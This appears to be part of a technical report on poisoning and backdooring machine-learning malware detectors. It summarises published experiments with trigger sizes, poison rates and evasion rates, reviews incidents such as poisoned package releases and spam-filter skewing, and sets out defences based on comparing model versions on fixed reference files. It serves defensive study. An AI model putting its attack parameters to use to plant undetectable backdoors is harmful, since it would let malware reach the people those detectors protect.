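A valid signature also can't show that the person who used the key had permission. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes Miasma, a worm that spread through software packages in June 2026. The attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 packages under a Red Hat name. The signing system worked as intended, so these versions carried signatures under SLSA, a framework meant to guarantee the integrity of the software supply chain.

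An official name is even weaker evidence than a signature that an update is safe. In *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, Kovacs (2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, stole credentials for cloud and development services. This case and the Miasma attack involved ordinary software, but companies distribute detector models through similar build and publishing systems.

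Along with the finished model, a company can sign a provenance record that lists the training files, the source of each label, the version of the training code, any base model and the person who approved the release. Such a record makes it harder to swap the data unnoticed after approval. If someone later finds that a file was poisoned, the company can look up which models it trained on that file. But a signature doesn't show that the labels are correct. *Agents of Chaos* concludes more generally that signatures, hashes and similar records improve transparency but don't establish on their own that a system behaves safely.

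### Documented incidents

In the best-known case of possible poisoning in a malware feed, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family on VirusTotal. According to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), all the samples had the same compile time, and the researchers found that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to produce variants of one original file. Some of the variants did not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the ransomware family.

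An earlier entry for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, *added VirusTotal case-study*, goes further and states that the variants poisoned the dataset used to identify the family. Its evidence is that several vendors classified the files as ransomware, but it doesn't measure a model's errors before and after the alleged poisoning. Since the variants were labelled malicious, the more likely harm would be false alarms or confusion between families. The case shows that someone could flood a shared feed with altered samples, but not that a detector began to miss malware as a result.

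There is better evidence that attackers have deliberately tried to influence a deployed classifier, but it comes from spam filtering. In 2008, Nelson and co-authors showed in experiments that an attacker who controls part of a spam filter's training data can make it block legitimate mail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes real attempts against Gmail, in which groups of spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail in the hope that the filter would learn to let it through. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He called this kind of attack model skewing and said it was the most common form of poisoning that his team observed.

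The defender observed these attempts first-hand, so the evidence of intent is strong, but the number of attempts doesn't show how much additional spam, if any, reached users. Spam filters are also easier to influence this way, because users can label messages with a click, whereas someone who submits a file to VirusTotal has to change the verdicts of many independent engines.

Trend Micro has submitted another case to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The company says it is based on a real-world data poisoning attack against an AI model hosted in the cloud. That supports the claim that such attacks occur outside the laboratory, but it is not evidence that a detector missed malware.

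The public evidence that poisoning or model tampering has harmed a deployed threat detector is weak, because none of these accounts includes a measured loss of recall that was traced to an attacker. The laboratory evidence is much stronger, but most of it comes from experiments that start with the tampered files already in the training set with the labels the attacker wants.

The lack of confirmed cases offers only limited reassurance. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points out that victims are reluctant to disclose such attacks and attackers have no reason to advertise them. A security company has a commercial reason to keep quiet about a detector that missed malware. It may also not know about the attack, because its ordinary tests can miss it.

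## How poisoned training makes a detector miss chosen attacks

A learned detector scores a pattern by how often it appeared in malicious and in benign training files. Suppose 200 files labelled malicious and 50 labelled benign contain the same pattern, such as an unusual combination of header values. A detector using only this pattern would give a file that contains it a 0.8 probability of being malware. An attacker then adds 1,000 files that carry the pattern and the label "benign". Now only 200 of the 1,250 files with the pattern are labelled malicious, and the probability falls to 0.16. The added files amount to about 0.17% of a training set of 600,000 files, the size of EMBER's.

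Before the attack, only one training file in 2,400 contained the pattern. If it is just as rare in the company's test files, the detector's overall accuracy barely changes.

Poisoning can make a detector miss malware in three ways. Wrong labels can lower recall on a group of files with similar features, without the attacker having to mark later malware. A backdoor lets through any malware that carries the trigger. A selective backdoor does this for only one malware family, and the detector still flags other malware with the same trigger.

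### How trees and neural networks learn an exception

A decision tree can learn the exception in the example by testing for the pattern. Files that contain the pattern then reach their own leaf, and training sets that leaf's value from their labels. The 1,000 added files outweigh the 200 malicious ones, so the leaf lowers a file's score instead of raising it.

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps, each of which reduces the errors on a batch of files. Many files with the same pattern and the same label push the weights in the same direction, until the boundary between malicious and benign shifts enough that files with the pattern get that label. Severi and colleagues explain that poisoning works best when there are many poisoned files, when few ordinary files resemble them, or when the detector was already unsure about files of that kind.

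Other features can resist the change, because a detector adds up evidence from the whole file. One can measure the evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of malware divided by the probability of benign software. In the counting example, the pattern contributed +1.39 before the poisoning and −1.66 after it, a drop of about 3. Suppose two malicious files contain the pattern, and their other features contribute +5 and +2.5:

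| Evidence from other features | Score before poisoning | Score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| +2.5 | 0.980 | 0.699 |

At a threshold of 0.871, the detector flags both files before the poisoning. Afterwards, it still flags the file with strong evidence against it but misses the other.

Real detectors combine features in more complicated ways than this sum. A trigger of several features can override more evidence, because training can treat the whole combination as an exception. Severi and colleagues found that some combinations of only three or four feature values matched no ordinary file in their data. With such a trigger, no malicious training file contradicts the benign label on the poisoned files.

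The label matters as well as the pattern. With the usual training objective, each file pushes its own score up or down by the detector's error, the difference between the score and the label (1 for malware, 0 for benign software). A malicious file that scores 0.98 but is labelled benign gives a push of 0.98, which is 49 times stronger than the 0.02 push from a correctly labelled benign file that scores 0.02. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *RAMP* that correctly labelled poison therefore does little to teach an already trained detector a trigger, but they report that an attacker can overcome this.

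The obstacle is smaller when a company trains a detector from scratch. Every file starts with roughly the same score, so correctly labelled files also change the detector strongly early in training.

### Wrong labels and lost recall

An attacker can make a detector miss certain malware by first getting similar malware into its training set with benign labels. One way to get those labels is to mislead antivirus engines, as Yang and colleagues did in their Bi-Iocane experiments.

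Košťál and Jureček measured this with the altered malware from their evasion tests. They trained new decision trees on Windows files, added some of the altered malware to the training set, mislabelled as benign, and kept the rest for testing. Without the additions, 26.1% of the altered test files evaded the detector. When the mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% evaded it. The F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.996 in both cases, and it fell only to 0.991 when mislabelled files made up 20% of the training data.

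Košťál and Jureček also varied the share of added files with wrong labels. When at most 10% of the labels were wrong, the added files generally made the detector better at catching altered malware. When 20% or more were wrong, more altered malware evaded the detector at every amount of poison they tried. On a second, more varied collection, the detector still improved with 20% of the labels wrong, and in some settings with 30%. The share of wrong labels a company can tolerate therefore depends on its data.

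The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% comes from the less realistic of the two collections. It contained only 17 malware families, with many similar files, and a detector trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second collection. In the second collection, 72.9% of the altered files evaded the detector before any poisoning, so poisoning could not raise that rate as much, although mostly wrong labels still raised it.

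The same few programs also produced the altered files used for both training and testing, and may have left similar traces in all of them. The detector may have learned to treat those traces as benign. If so, they acted like an accidental trigger, and malware altered in another way might not have benefited as much from the poisoning. Košťál and Jureček discovered only after the poisoning experiments that one of the programs sometimes produced identical output from different files. They expect that this fault had little effect on the results.

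### When the threshold accounts for the loss

Dolejš and colleagues measured recall on ordinary malware instead. In the worst case from their simulated feed, with 2.85% mislabelled malware, the results were:

| | Clean detector | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| False positive rate | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| Threshold | 0.597 | 0.794 |
| AUC | 0.9922 | 0.9918 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Out of 10,000 random pairs of one malicious and one benign file, the clean detector would rank about 9,922 correctly and the poisoned one about 9,918, so the poisoning barely affected the ranking.

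A rough calculation shows how much of the lost recall comes from the higher threshold. Assume that the scores of malicious files and of benign files, suitably rescaled, follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then

d = z(recall) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For the clean detector, d is 1.62 + 1.85 = 3.47. For the poisoned detector, it is 1.08 + 2.36 = 3.44, so the curves are almost as far apart as before.

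If the company had kept the clean detector and raised its threshold until the false positive rate fell to 0.0092, z(recall) would have been 3.47 − 2.36 = 1.11, or a recall of about 0.867. On this estimate, the threshold accounts for about 8.0 of the 8.7 percentage points of lost recall. The remaining 0.7 of a point is too small to mean much, because the estimate depends on the assumed bell curves and the experiment used a reduced set of 12,500 files.

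The other four alterations lowered recall only to about 93%, and the same calculation gives a d of about 3.54 for them. This is slightly above the clean detector's d, so the higher threshold can explain the whole loss of recall.

The mislabelled files themselves probably pushed the threshold up. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.5%. Suppose a company with the same target sets its threshold on 10,000 files labelled benign, which allows 50 false alarms. If 300 of those files are really malware and get high scores, they count as false alarms, and the company must raise the threshold until no more than 50 files exceed it. Setting the threshold on separately verified benign files would avoid this.

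A raised threshold also exposes customers to malware. Unlike a learned exception, it affects any malware that scores between the old and new thresholds, and the company can reverse it without retraining.

But a stable AUC doesn't rule out a targeted attack. If a detector began to rank 0.1% of the malware below every benign file, its AUC would fall by at most 0.001. Dolejš and colleagues report results only for their ordinary test files, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the poisoned detector also learned to miss the altered malware.

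Correct labels prevented the damage in this experiment, though Dolejš and colleagues give no figures. Košťál and Jureček similarly found that correctly labelled additions improved their detector. In both experiments the added files were malware. A clean-label backdoor attack instead adds benign files, so it can succeed even when every label is correct.

### Backdoors that work for any malware

Let F be a detector trained on clean data and G the backdoored one. Both give 1 for malware and 0 for benign software, and x + t is the file x with the trigger added. An ideal backdoor meets these conditions:

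- G(x) = F(x) for every ordinary file x.
- F(x + t) = 1 and G(x + t) = 0 for every malicious file x that the clean detector catches.

The first condition means that a test on ordinary files gives the same result for both detectors. The second means that the trigger fools only the backdoored one. If the trigger also fooled the clean detector, the attacker would not need to poison the training data.

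Severi and colleagues (USENIX Security 2021) were among the first to test such backdoors on malware detectors. They added altered but correctly labelled benign files to the EMBER training set and retrained EMBER's model of 100 decision trees. They then put the trigger into malware that the clean detector had caught, so accuracy on those files started at 100%. With 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, and a trigger of eight features, accuracy on triggered malware fell to an average of 2.8%. Average accuracy on ordinary files and the false positive rate each changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

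The result depended on both the amount of poison and the size of the trigger. The table gives the percentage of triggered malware that the trees still caught under the attack that was most effective with eight features:

| Features in the trigger | 0.25% poison | 0.5% poison | 1% poison | 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.9 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 20.1 |
| 8 | 30.9 | 10.1 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

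With a larger trigger, the attacker needed less poison. Sixteen features and 0.25% poison had about the same effect as eight features and 1%.

A neural network trained on the same features was harder to fool and didn't follow this pattern. With a 16-feature trigger of the same type, more poison made the attack weaker. The network caught 21% of triggered malware at 0.5% poison, 37% at 1% and 54% at 2%. Enlarging the trigger to 128 features made the attack much stronger, and the network caught less than 2% of triggered malware at 1% poison.

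In these experiments, the attacker knew everything about the detector and could change any feature. In a real program, many features are hard to set directly or depend on one another. Severi and colleagues found only 17 of EMBER's 2,351 features that they could change independently in arbitrary Windows programs. They describe the attack as slightly less effective when limited to these features, but the loss looks more than slight in the runs they used to test defences. With 1% poison, the trees in those runs still caught 56% to 83% of triggered malware, depending on how the trigger was chosen.

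Further limits made the attack even less effective. An attacker who could change only the 17 features and had no access to the detector reduced its accuracy on triggered malware to about 55%. When the attacker also knew only 20% of the training data and used a less conspicuous trigger, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points with 1% poison and about 40 points with 4%.

The trigger can also break the malware. Severi and colleagues tried to add one trigger to 100 malicious programs, and only 47 received it and still behaved maliciously in a sandbox. With most of the others, either the trigger couldn't be added or the program no longer did anything malicious. Adding the trigger to benign programs failed about as often, but all those that received it still counted as benign.

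The attack also worked on other file types. With 1.5% poison, a PDF malware detector caught 21% of triggered malware on average, though results varied widely between runs when there was less poison. With 2% poison, an Android detector caught 43%.

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, tested the same kinds of trigger on newer data. They used 1% poison and counted an attack as successful when the backdoored detector passed triggered malware that the clean one caught. When they poisoned randomly chosen benign files, the triggers succeeded 47% to 78% of the time on the 2018 version of EMBER, but only 7% to 16% on EMBER2024's 64-bit Windows files. When they poisoned benign files that resembled malware, the two strongest triggers succeeded 98% to 99% of the time on both datasets.

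The choice of benign files may matter so much because the detector learns more from files on which it makes larger errors. A benign file that resembles malware gets a higher score, so the error is larger. The gap between the two datasets is harder to explain, because EMBER2024 differs from the older set in several ways, including its number of features and the age of its files. Utomo and colleagues changed only the lists of features and did not build altered programs, so they couldn't check whether the malware would still run.

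### Backdoors that serve one family

A malware author gains nothing by protecting other people's malware. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, a preprint from the group behind BODMAS, therefore designed a backdoor that works only for the attacker's own family, partly to make it harder for backdoor detectors to find. It should leave ordinary files unaffected, as before, and meet three further conditions:

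- G(x + t) = 0 for malware x from the chosen family.
- G(x + t) = 1 for all other malware x.
- G(x + t) = 0 for benign files x.

The detector lets a file through only if it has both the trigger and the family's shared traits. A company could test the detector on old samples of the family and find nothing wrong, because those samples don't carry the trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malicious. The detector was a neural network with 10,000 features. They poisoned only 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 benign apps, and kept the labels correct. For ten randomly selected families, the share of triggered malware that got past the detector ranged from 74% to 98%. The clean detector had an F1 score of 0.926, and the poisoned ones scored between 0.923 and 0.928. Five of the families show how the results varied:

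| Family | Apps | Triggered apps missed | Triggered malware from other families missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

The backdoor for Leadbolt was highly selective, but the one for Cussul let through two thirds of the other malware that carried its trigger. Yang and colleagues found that the features common in Cussul and Tencentprotect are also common in other malware, which makes it hard for a detector to learn an exception for those families alone.

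Airpush was the hardest family to protect because many of its apps have a large number of malicious features. The small trigger may not have been enough to outweigh them, as with the file that had +5 of other evidence in the earlier example. Different settings raised the success rate for Airpush to 91%, but the backdoor also let through 42% of other malware carrying the trigger.

Yang and colleagues added about two thirds of a family's ordinary samples to the training set, correctly labelled as malware, but the backdoor still succeeded at least 88% of the time for each of the three families they tested. The added samples didn't carry the trigger, so they gave the detector no direct evidence against the exception.

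Limiting the attacker's knowledge had a more uneven effect. When the attacker could use only 10% of the training data to design the trigger, the success rate was 95% for Mobisec, 75% for Leadbolt and 49% for Tencentprotect. With triggers made from code that could be added to real apps, the rates were 93%, 79% and 92%, respectively.

The experiment covers old Android malware and one type of detector. Yang and colleagues split the apps into training and test sets at random to exclude the effects of concept drift. A real attacker would need the backdoor to work on malware written after the poisoning, which may share fewer traits with the samples used to design the trigger.

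### Why detectors that read raw bytes resisted

In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!* (2023), D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano got much weaker results from simple clean-label attacks. They tested MalConv and AvastNet, two neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. They first trained each network on 500,000 files and then updated it with about 64,000 newer ones, some of them poisoned. The trigger was a random sequence of bytes, which they added to benign files for training and to 4,000 malicious files for testing.

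MalConv missed at most 8.5% of the triggered malware, even when poisoned files made up 30% of the training data. After a clean update, it missed 4% of the same files, so the backdoor had little effect. AvastNet missed up to 39.4% when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and larger amounts of poison did not raise that rate.

The same networks were vulnerable under other conditions. The table shows the best result for each type of attack on MalConv:

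| Labels | Trigger | Poison | Triggered malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Random bytes | 30% | 8.5% |
| Wrong | Random bytes | 30% | 91% |
| Correct | Fitted to the network, with full knowledge of it | 0.1% | 100% |
| Correct | Fitted to a substitute network, with 20% of the original training data | 3% | 38% |
| Correct | Fitted to a substitute network, with none of the training data | 9% | 32% |

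The poison percentages may not be directly comparable. D'Onghia and colleagues describe 0.1% as 32 files in an update of 32,000, but they give 3% and 9% as about 15,000 and 45,000 files, which would be shares of the original 500,000.

Wrong labels made the random trigger effective, but they could also lower accuracy enough for a company to notice. The attack that fooled MalConv 91% of the time reduced its accuracy on ordinary files by 7.4 percentage points. A subtler version fooled it 79% of the time without lowering its recall on ordinary malware.

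D'Onghia and colleagues suggest that the networks' pooling layers explain why the simple trigger failed. These layers condense the signals from different parts of a file, often by keeping only the strongest, so a weak signal from the trigger may never reach the part of the network that makes the decision. A trigger fitted to the network produces a signal strong enough to get through. The difference in results supports this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the pooling layers.

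D'Onghia and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with those of Severi and colleagues or *Jigsaw Puzzle*, because the detectors and file types differ. But the results conflict less than they seem to, because the Milan results themselves vary almost as widely. The same network missed between 8.5% and 100% of triggered malware, depending on the labels and on how well the trigger fitted the network. The earlier attacks used triggers chosen with the help of a model, so they more closely resemble the Milan attack that succeeded than the one that failed.

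Other differences probably contributed. A detector with a fixed list of features receives the trigger as particular values in particular positions, whereas a network that reads raw bytes has to learn to find it in a long file. Severi and colleagues retrained their detectors on the full training set with the poison included. The Milan networks had already learned from clean files and made only small errors on most benign ones. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

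The danger from an outside attacker depends most on how much the attacker knows about the detector. In the Milan experiments, the success rate fell from 100% to between 32% and 38% when the attacker had to use a substitute network, even with far more poison. Poisoning 9% of a commercial training set of 100 million files would require an attacker to supply nine million files. An insider, or someone who had stolen the model, would need neither a substitute network nor that much poison.

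## Comparing each new model version with the last on fixed test files

A company can run the old and new versions of the detector on the same files and compare the verdicts file by file to look for targeted damage that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. It keeps these files in a reference set, a protected collection of verified items that it never uses for training. Using a fixed set of files is the simplest way to measure behavioural drift, which is change over time in a model's own outputs.

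### What fixed files can reveal

Suppose a detector flagged 2% of all files in March and, after an update, 1.5% in April. The new version may miss more malware, or customers may have received less of it. If the company runs both versions on the same 20,000 files, any difference in the results must come from the detector's model, its threshold or the code that extracts the features.

For the same reason, a reference set can't reveal concept drift. In *BODMAS*, Yang and colleagues followed the EMBER model for a year as it lost recall on new malware. The model never changed, so its results on a fixed set of files would have stayed the same every month.

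A change in threshold can look like a change in what the model has learned. In the simulated feed that Dolejš and colleagues studied, for example, the higher threshold probably caused most of the lost recall. It therefore helps to compare the versions twice. The first comparison uses the thresholds that the company plans to ship and shows what customers will experience. The second resets both thresholds to give the same false positive rate on verified benign files and shows whether the new version ranks files differently.

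Cisco's *Consistent Security Model Deployment with FPR Calibration* describes how the company matches false positive rates across releases using only the scores of benign traffic. Cisco's rule of thumb is that estimating a false positive rate p to within half its value takes about 16/p benign samples, which is 16,000 for a rate of 0.1% and 160,000 for 0.01%.

### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is an item that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. For a reference set of N files, the two rates are:

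- Negative flip rate (NFR) = (files that only the old version got right) / N
- Positive flip rate (PFR) = (files that only the new version gets right) / N

Let B be the share of files that both versions classify correctly. The old version's accuracy is B + NFR, and the new version's is B + PFR. Subtracting one from the other gives:

accuracy(old) − accuracy(new) = NFR − PFR

Large changes in opposite directions can therefore cancel out. The table shows an invented example with 10,000 malicious files, for which accuracy is the same as recall:

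| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 9,220 | 280 |
| Old version missed | 300 | 200 |

The new version misses 280 files that the old one caught, even though overall recall rises from 95% to 95.2%. These misses may be harmless noise if they are spread across hundreds of families, but if 240 of them come from one family, the company should not release the update before it knows why.

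In an experiment at FireEye, Krisiloff retrained a decision-tree model on EMBER files, and its accuracy on later files rose from 99.10% to 99.33%. The retrained model also made 246 errors that the old model had not made, a negative flip rate of 0.12%. By the formula above, the positive flip rate was about 0.35%, or roughly 700 files.

Flips among benign files are almost unavoidable when a company holds the false positive rate constant. The security company CrowdStrike gives the example of ten benign files and a threshold that allows one false alarm. A new version can clear the file that the old one flagged only if it flags another file instead. In one of CrowdStrike's experiments, a model retrained with 10% more data raised 497 false alarms, 59 of them on files that the old model had passed.

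Flip rates also don't show score changes that don't cross the threshold. If the scores of a whole family fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and the threshold is 0.871, no file flips, but the family is much closer to escaping detection. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers, explains that small margins make later flips more likely because a slight shift in the decision boundary is enough to cause them. A company that stores each reference file's score as well as its verdict can notice the decline one update earlier.

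### How averages hide the loss of one family

Suppose a family makes up 0.5% of all malware, and a poisoned update cuts the detector's recall on it from 95% to 20%. If nothing else changes, total recall falls by

0.005 × 75 points = 0.375 points.

The share of all files that the detector flags changes even less. If malware makes up 1% of files, that share falls by

0.01 × 0.375 points = 0.00375 points.

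A million files would include 10,000 malicious ones, 50 of them from this family. The old version would catch about 47 of the 50 and the new version 10. If the detector raised about 10,000 alerts on these files before the update, it would raise about 37 fewer after it, too small a change to notice in a daily total. On a reference set with 60 files from the family, the same update would cut detections from about 57 to 12.

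### How many files flip in ordinary updates

Tampering has to stand out against the flips that updates cause without it. Ghiani and colleagues measured these flips on two Android datasets, ELSA (75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019) and TESSERACT (about 237,000 apps from 2014 to 2018). They divided each dataset into three-month periods, updated the detectors once per period and compared each version with the one before. After every update, they tested the detectors on held-back apps from the current period and all earlier ones.

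They used a linear classifier and a small neural network, both trained on features such as an app's permissions and the system functions it calls, and a larger network that reads the app's sequence of instructions. The table gives the average share of malicious apps that flipped from detected to missed in one update:

| Detector and dataset | Update on all data so far | Update on new data only | New data, with regression-aware training |
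|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, ELSA | 1.16% | 3.17% | 1.05% |
| Small neural network, TESSERACT | 0.54% | 2.92% | 1.75% |
| Linear classifier, ELSA | 2.38% | 6.13% | 1.71% |
| Larger neural network, ELSA | 2.91% | 7.08% | 3.35% |

Ghiani and colleagues say the problem affects up to 3% to 6% of malware. Most continual learning methods, which are meant to preserve old knowledge, did little to reduce it. With two of them, the small network's flip rates on ELSA were 3.40% and 3.46%, slightly higher than with no protection. Benign apps flipped much less often, under 0.5% of the time for the small network.

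These rates are uncertain because the test sets were small. Each three-month period of ELSA had about 125 malicious test apps, so a rate of 3% means about four apps. The average of 3.17% had a standard deviation of 1.56 points. If a new model stopped detecting three quarters of a family that makes up 0.5% of malware, the total flip rate would rise by only 0.375 points, well within that variation. The company has to count flips separately for each family to find a targeted attack.

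The normal rate also depends on the detector. Even if all 246 new errors in Krisiloff's experiment had been on malware, they would have affected only about 0.25% of the malicious test files. A company therefore has to measure its own normal rate instead of using one from a published study.

### Training that discourages flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced a training method that discourages negative flips, and Ghiani and colleagues applied it to malware. The usual objective rewards a model for matching the labels. The method adds a penalty when the new model's raw scores differ from those of the old model. For each training file, the penalty is

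(α + β·c) × ½ × (distance between new and old scores)²

where c is 1 if the old model's verdict matched the file's label and 0 if it didn't. The constant α ties the new model to the old one on every file, and β strengthens the tie on files that the old model got right.

For image classifiers, Yan and colleagues reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% with almost no change in the overall error rate. Ghiani and colleagues report that the method roughly halved flips for malware, though individual reductions ranged from about a tenth to about three quarters.

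The improvement in flip rates sometimes came with a large drop in recall. The larger network's recall fell from 76% to 64%. The small network's recall fell from 71% to 62% in Ghiani and colleagues' tests on current and future TESSERACT apps. Some of the improvement in flip rates may therefore come from detectors that caught less malware in the first place and so had fewer detections to lose.

If the old model is poisoned, this training could also preserve the planted error. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) point out that α makes the new model imitate the old one on all files. Ghiani and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5, so files the old model got wrong still had two thirds of the weight of files it got right.

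As a simplified example, suppose the poisoned old model gives a malicious file a log-odds score of −3, or a probability of 0.05 that it is malware, and the file is correctly labelled in the new training data. If the penalty has the same weight as the usual objective and the new model can choose this file's score freely, the best compromise is about −2.1, or a probability of 0.11. The new model still misses the file despite the correct label. With α set to 0, only the label would influence the score.

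Wrong labels are worse, because they make the old model's error count as a correct answer. If the training set still contains malware labelled benign, and the old model learned to classify it as benign, then c is 1 and the full penalty discourages the new model from correcting the error. Setting α to 0 doesn't help here.

Krisiloff's alternative has a similar weakness. It gives less weight to training files that the old model misclassified, so training penalises a repeated mistake less than a new one. This cut new errors from 0.12% to 0.09% of files and raised accuracy slightly. Krisiloff suggests accuracy may have risen because some of the files given less weight had wrong labels. If the old model is clean, the weighting should reduce the influence of newly mislabelled malware, because the old model will disagree with the labels. But if the old model is poisoned, the weighting reduces the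 influence of correctly labelled files that could undo the poisoning.

These risks follow from how the methods work, but the experiments don't measure them. Ghiani and colleagues assumed correct labels throughout. Such training also makes the new version resemble the last one, so comparing the two would show few flips even if both had the same planted error.

### Testing one family at a time

Suppose a company has 60 reference files for each of 400 families, and an update trained on unpoisoned data flips an average of 3% of a family's files, or 1.8 files, from detected to missed. The company needs to know how many flips should raise an alarm.

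If flips are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution. The probability of at least k flips among 60 files is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(60, i) × 0.03^i × 0.97^(60−i), summed from i = k to 60,

where C(60, i) is the number of ways to choose i files out of 60.

An alarm at five flips would be reasonable for a single family, since an unpoisoned update would trigger it only 3.4% of the time. Across 400 families, the same rule would produce about 14 false alarms with every update. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the company can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by 400 and so allows each family a 0.0125% chance of a false alarm.

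| Alarm at | Chance for one family | Expected false alarms in 400 families |
|---|---|---|
| 5 flips | 3.4% | 13.6 |
| 8 flips | 0.042% | 0.17 |
| 9 flips | 0.0073% | 0.03 |

Eight flips are too likely to occur by chance, so the company sets the alarm at nine, or 15% of the family's files.

If tampering lowers the detector's recall on a family by another 10 points, the flip rate rises from 3% to 13%, and the average number of flips rises from 1.8 to 7.8. The chance of reaching nine flips is 38%, so the company would probably miss the attack. It would catch a 20-point loss 95% of the time. A 50-point loss would cause about 32 flips on average, and the chance of fewer than nine is below one in a billion.

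Reducing the normal flip rate makes smaller attacks easier to find. At a normal rate of 1%, the company could set the alarm at six flips, and its chance of catching a 10-point loss would rise from 38% to 66%. This is a good reason to use regression-aware training when the old version is known to be clean.

### Why similar files flip together

The binomial calculation assumes that each file flips independently, but files from one malware family often don't. According to *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022), files in a family or subfamily tend to have identical feature sets. A detector gives identical inputs the same score, so files with identical features flip together or not at all. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) adds that a shared packing tool can make files from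 one family look alike, and gives the example of two Android apps that differ only in a signing certificate and a version string.

Suppose the 60 files consist of 20 groups of three near-copies, and each group always flips as a whole. An alarm at nine files now requires only three groups to flip, which an honest update would cause 2.1% of the time. Across 400 families, that makes about eight false alarms per update instead of 0.03. To bring false alarms back under control, the company has to wait for six groups, or 18 files:

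| Loss of recall | Independent files, alarm at 9 | Groups of three, alarm at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 38% | 4% |
| 20 points | 95% | 30% |
| 50 points | over 99.99% | 99% |

The 60 files now provide only as much evidence as 20 different ones. The test still catches an attack that makes the detector miss half of a family, but it doesn't catch most smaller losses. Replacing near-copies with more varied members of the family helps more than simply adding files. Real groups are less regular than those in this example, so the company can't calculate the right alarm level from a formula alone.

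### A baseline from clean retrainings

A better way to set the alarm level is to retrain the detector several times on clean data and count how many files flip in each family. Each retraining uses a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Near-copies also flip together in these retrainings, so the counts already account for this effect.

Random choices in training can alone cause many flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) trained two kinds of malware detector, decision trees and a neural network, with five random seeds each and published the spread of results. They advise examining this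 variation before comparing models.

With 19 clean retrainings, a company can set a single alarm for all 400 families. For each retraining, it compares the result with the old version, measures how far each family's flips exceed that family's usual number, and records the largest excess. It then does the same for the proposed update and raises the alarm if the update's largest excess is the highest of the 20. If the update were another clean retraining, this would happen only 5% of the time. The method allows for near-copies and the number of families. The company should measure each excess relative to the family's usual variation, because some families always flip more than others and one unstable family could otherwise determine the alarm level for all the rest.

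The company must do the retrainings on data that it trusts. A new seed doesn't remove poisoned files, so if the company retrained on the suspect data, every copy could learn the planted error, and the loss would look normal. But retraining only on old, trusted data underestimates the normal rate of flips, because an unpoisoned update also learns from new files, which cause flips of their own. The company can estimate these extra flips from past updates that it has since checked. Training a large detector 19 extra times is expensive, so a company might do it a few times a year and use the same baseline in between.

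### What the reference set needs

Bursztein recommends a similar collection, a "golden dataset" of selected attacks and normal content that a new classifier must classify accurately before launch. Its value depends on which files it contains and who can change them.

The labels need better evidence than antivirus votes, since an attacker may have influenced those votes. *AndroTruth* (2025), an Android collection, takes its labels from experts' technical reports, and some of its samples from the Gigabud family had no antivirus detections. A company that selected its reference files by votes would leave such samples out or, worse, label them benign. For benign files, Dambra, Han and colleagues installed programs from a moderated software repository on a clean computer and collected 16,611 files (*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, 2023). They still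 excluded any file that more than three antivirus products flagged.

Family names are less reliable than the label "malware". When Dambra and colleagues rechecked their samples after 54 days, the family label had changed for 9.7% of them. If six of a family's 60 reference files really belong to other families, the test can still detect a large loss but is less able to detect a small one.

Collecting enough files is hard except for the larger families. Dambra and colleagues wanted 100 files from each of 1,000 families. They searched more than 44 million VirusTotal reports and found 13,894 families, but only 780 had 100 files, and 670 remained after further checks. A reference set of 400 families with 60 files each is therefore realistic for a large company, but it would leave out most families.

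Small families are still worth testing. With 12 independent files per family and a normal flip rate of 3%, setting the alarm at five flips keeps false alarms rare even across 1,500 families. The alarm would catch a 50-percentage-point drop in a family's detection rate 86% of the time, but a 20-point drop only 12% of the time.

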